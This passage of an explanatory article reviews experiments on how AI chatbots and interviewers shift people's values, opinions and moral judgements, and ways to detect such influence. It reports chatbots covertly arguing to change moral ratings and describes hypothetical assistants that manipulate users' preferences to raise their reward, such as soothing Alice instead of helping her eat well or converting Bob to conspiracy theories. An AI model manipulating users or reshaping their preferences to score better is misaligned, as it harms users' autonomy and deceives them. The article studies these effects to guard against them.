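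Rahman and colleagues cannot tell why the conversations influenced people. The chatbot groups spent nearly four minutes longer than the control group on the second dilemma. The control group's text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, whereas the chatbots could raise new ones. The cause could therefore be the extra thinking time, the new points or the exchange itself.

There was no human interviewer for comparison. A friend who helped people think through the same dilemma might have shifted their values just as far, or in another direction. Researchers have often shifted people's reported values without AI. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 such experiments, which found small to medium effects, and other work suggesting that just asking people about their values can change those values. But the experiments in the review mostly drew attention to particular values or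 challenged them, while the chatbots' instructions did not name any.

All three models moved people in nearly the same direction. Rahman and colleagues suggest this may reflect bias in the models, because earlier audits found commercial models lean towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and any conversation about what to weigh in a hard decision might make people think more about what the decision-maker stands to gain.

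Each conversation also opened with a prewritten message asking the chatbot what to consider, so the chatbot offered its suggestions before the participant had said anything of their own. An interviewer who mostly asks and listens might influence people less. But participants were advising strangers, and people talking about their own jobs or families might confide more and be easier to influence.

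### Opinions and moral judgements

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, found that a spoken conversation can move opinions too. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Some then talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o about it for roughly ten minutes, while a control group briefly recorded their own views.

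The researchers never told the model to persuade anyone. When they told it to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions moved 0.96 points that way compared with the control group. When it maintained the opposite, they moved 0.38 points the other way. When it had no assigned position, they still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

The researchers used a second language model to code how GPT-4o had argued, and checked its coding against human judgements. Even without an assigned position, GPT-4o introduced new facts or examples in 73% of conversations, and in nearly all of them it recast something the person had said. An interviewer who does this contributes to the answer, even if every question sounds neutral. The study covered one topic and one older model, and measured opinions only immediately afterwards. A short recording also involves less thought than a ten-minute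 discussion, so the time people spent on the question may again explain part of the difference.

Directed conversations can have longer-lasting effects. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. For half the acts, a chatbot spent five minutes secretly trying to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the person had rated the act above 5 out of 9, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. For the other half, participants chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

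| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings also tend to drift that way by chance when people repeat them, and this drift could be missed in the control average, which began near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out chance drift as the explanation for the change in ratings.

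Ratings stayed stable after the unrelated chats, which shows that merely talking to a chatbot for five minutes did not change moral judgements. It doesn't show that a neutral interview would also leave them unchanged, because nobody discussed the acts in those chats. An interviewer would try to explore the act without taking a side, and the experiment didn't include a conversation of that kind.

There is therefore little evidence on whether neutral conversations change preferences. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with a chatbot that argued for more, argued for less or stayed neutral. The neutral group's preferred spending fell by only 0.25 points on an eight-point scale, which could be chance, and there was no comparison group without a conversation. Rahman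 and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a neutral chatbot can change preferences, but it adds little support for that claim.

### Why the GATE check found no shift

Li and colleagues found no sign that GATE interviews had changed people's judgements, but they did not measure whether each person's values changed. They compared separate groups' verdicts on the test cases, without asking participants to judge any cases before the session or fill in a questionnaire about values.

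GATE may have changed nothing, or it may have changed priorities that its test cases did not involve. For example, a person could come to care more about success without changing their mind about whether an address ending in .edu is valid. The groups were also small enough that chance differences could hide a modest shift.

### Preferences made by the question

So far, a shift in people's values during the conversation has looked like a measurement error. This assumes that they had definite values beforehand. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on that assumption in 1971 with experiments on gambling.

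Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of winning £10 and another a 10% chance of winning £90. Each is worth £9 on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that many people choose the safer kind of bet but put a higher price on the long shot. One explanation is that people setting a price start from the size of the prize, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the chance of winning. The way the question is asked therefore affects the answer, and neither answer is obviously the person's real preference.

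The GATE participant who ruled out addresses like "user@domain.edu" and then accepted one may have had no settled view before being asked. An interviewer can't distort a preference that doesn't exist yet, but it can help form a bad one.

Broader values seem more stable. Rahman and colleagues compare their result to a compass needle briefly deflected by a magnet, which is consistent with the return towards the control group. Psychologists also find that people's ranking of values usually takes years to change, while the values on their minds at a given moment depend on the situation. A conversation about concerts may make the resident think of her own enjoyment for ten minutes even if she cares about her family, so a robot would be wrong to store her answer as permanent.

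But the passing answer may be the better one. She may have put her daughter's timetable first for years out of habit, and the conversation may have given her a rare chance to notice that she would like an afternoon for herself. So how quickly a change fades doesn't show whether it was a distortion or an improvement.

### Telling a good change from a bad one

The most natural test of a change in someone's values is whether they still endorse it later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where this test fails. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health, so it does that instead. Alice ends up eating badly and is glad of the assistant's help, because the change has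 altered the standard by which she judges it.

Waiting before checking people's values does not solve this problem. In the Hong Kong study, participants' moral judgements were still different two weeks after a chatbot had covertly influenced them, so the changed judgements would have passed a test that only checked whether a change lasted.

One could instead ask whether the person would have approved beforehand. Carroll and colleagues compare the two approaches mathematically. They write a person's reward function as R_θ, where θ is her state of mind, including her beliefs and emotions, and the AI system's actions can change θ. If s_t is the situation and a_t the system's action at step t, the system could try to maximise either of two totals:

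Σ_t R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) or Σ_t R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

There are two ways to total how well a system serves a person over time. The first judges each step by the person's state of mind at that step, and the second judges every step by their state of mind at the start. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them. The first showing scores −100 but makes him like them, so under the first total each later showing scores 100. Over three steps that total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system does best by converting him. Under the second total every showing scores −100, so the system does best by not showing him any.

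The second rule blocks learning as well as manipulation. It protects Bob only because he started out sceptical. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who begins using a therapy chatbot while he still approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that serves his original preferences would encourage this thinking, even if he was about to question it.

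Another test looks at how the change came about. The philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she would not resist the way it developed once she paid attention to it, with nothing impairing her reflection. Alice's case fails this test if she would object on learning why her assistant had stopped mentioning vegetables. The test also allows people to change for reasons they could not have foreseen, which the rule about Charlie does not.

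It is hard to apply because people seldom see the process. Teng and colleagues' participants found the chatbot that was trying to influence them about as likeable and convincing as the one that wasn't. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of the chatbot did not predict how far their values moved. Someone would have to tell them, but could say only that the conversations moved the group's values on average. The experiment doesn't show whether any one participant would have answered differently without the chatbot.

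How someone came to hold a value can also be a misleading guide to whether the value is worth holding. A man who takes up swimming because an advertisement shamed him may resent the advertisement and still be right to swim. People also get most of their values from an upbringing they didn't choose.

The Hong Kong results suggest testing whether a similar conversation could have moved people just as easily the other way. The same chatbot made some judgements stricter and others more lenient, depending on its instructions, so its success did not show that either change was an improvement. But when a conversation works better in one direction, the reason may be stronger arguments or a bias in the model. GPT-4o was more effective when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that this position suited the model's existing tendencies, but they point out that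 good arguments for the other side may be scarcer.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count when an AI system can change them. Each either permitted influence that seems wrong or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. Good and bad influence can produce the same numbers. If Bob disliked opera until the system played him some, and then loved it, the calculation would be identical, but most people would call it an education. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to judge which changes are good for a person, and that is another normative assumption.

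### What an interviewer can do

People often help friends whose wishes are changing, even though they have no theory that covers every case. An interviewer can also take practical precautions, some of which have been tried in the experiments.

The simplest way to check whether a conversation changed people's values is to ask about them both before and after, as Rahman and colleagues recommend. This shows how much each person's answers changed, though some of the change may be due to chance. Asking beforehand may also affect the later answers, because people may stick to their first answer for the sake of consistency. To make this less likely, Frantzi and colleagues asked about feminism only once beforehand and mixed in questions on other subjects.

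A control group shows how much of the average change is due to the conversation, but only relative to what the control group did, so the result can depend on whether that group read a text, recorded their views or chatted about dogs. None of these experiments included a group that talked to a human interviewer, so they cannot show whether a machine influences people more than a person would. A company planning a large consultation could randomly assign some people to talk to a person and others to write their answers without an interviewer.

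The interviewer can also vary the questions. For example, Anthropic could have asked half of the Claude users it interviewed about their fears before their hopes, to see how much the order affected their answers. Rahman and colleagues varied the order of the dilemmas and the sets of descriptions, but gave every chatbot the same instructions and opening message. They also used three different models, and all three moved people the same way, which suggests that switching between leading models is a weak safeguard.

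Some evidence supports asking people again after a delay. The effect on values had mostly faded within one further task, so even a short wait may remove some of it. But the effect of the covert arguments in Hong Kong lasted at least two weeks, so a delay will not remove every kind of influence. The experiments also didn't test whether the later answers better predict what people go on to do.

Warning people in advance may not help much. Rahman and colleagues cite research on writing assistants that favoured one side of a debate. Most users in that research did not notice the influence, and warnings did not reduce it.

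Finally, the interviewer can show people the record of their answers. People can already edit the values cards in the moral graph project, and participants in the CLIPR study mostly agreed with the rules it had inferred about them. Their agreement shows that they recognised the record, but they might also recognise it if the conversation had shaped both the record and their view of it. A stronger check would show people their answers from before and after the conversation side by side. The robot could tell the resident that she ranked family above her own enjoyment this morning and below it after they talked, and ask her what had changed. None of these experiments tried this. An open question would probably work better than a button marked "correct", because people who have answered an assistant's questions tend to check its conclusions less carefully.
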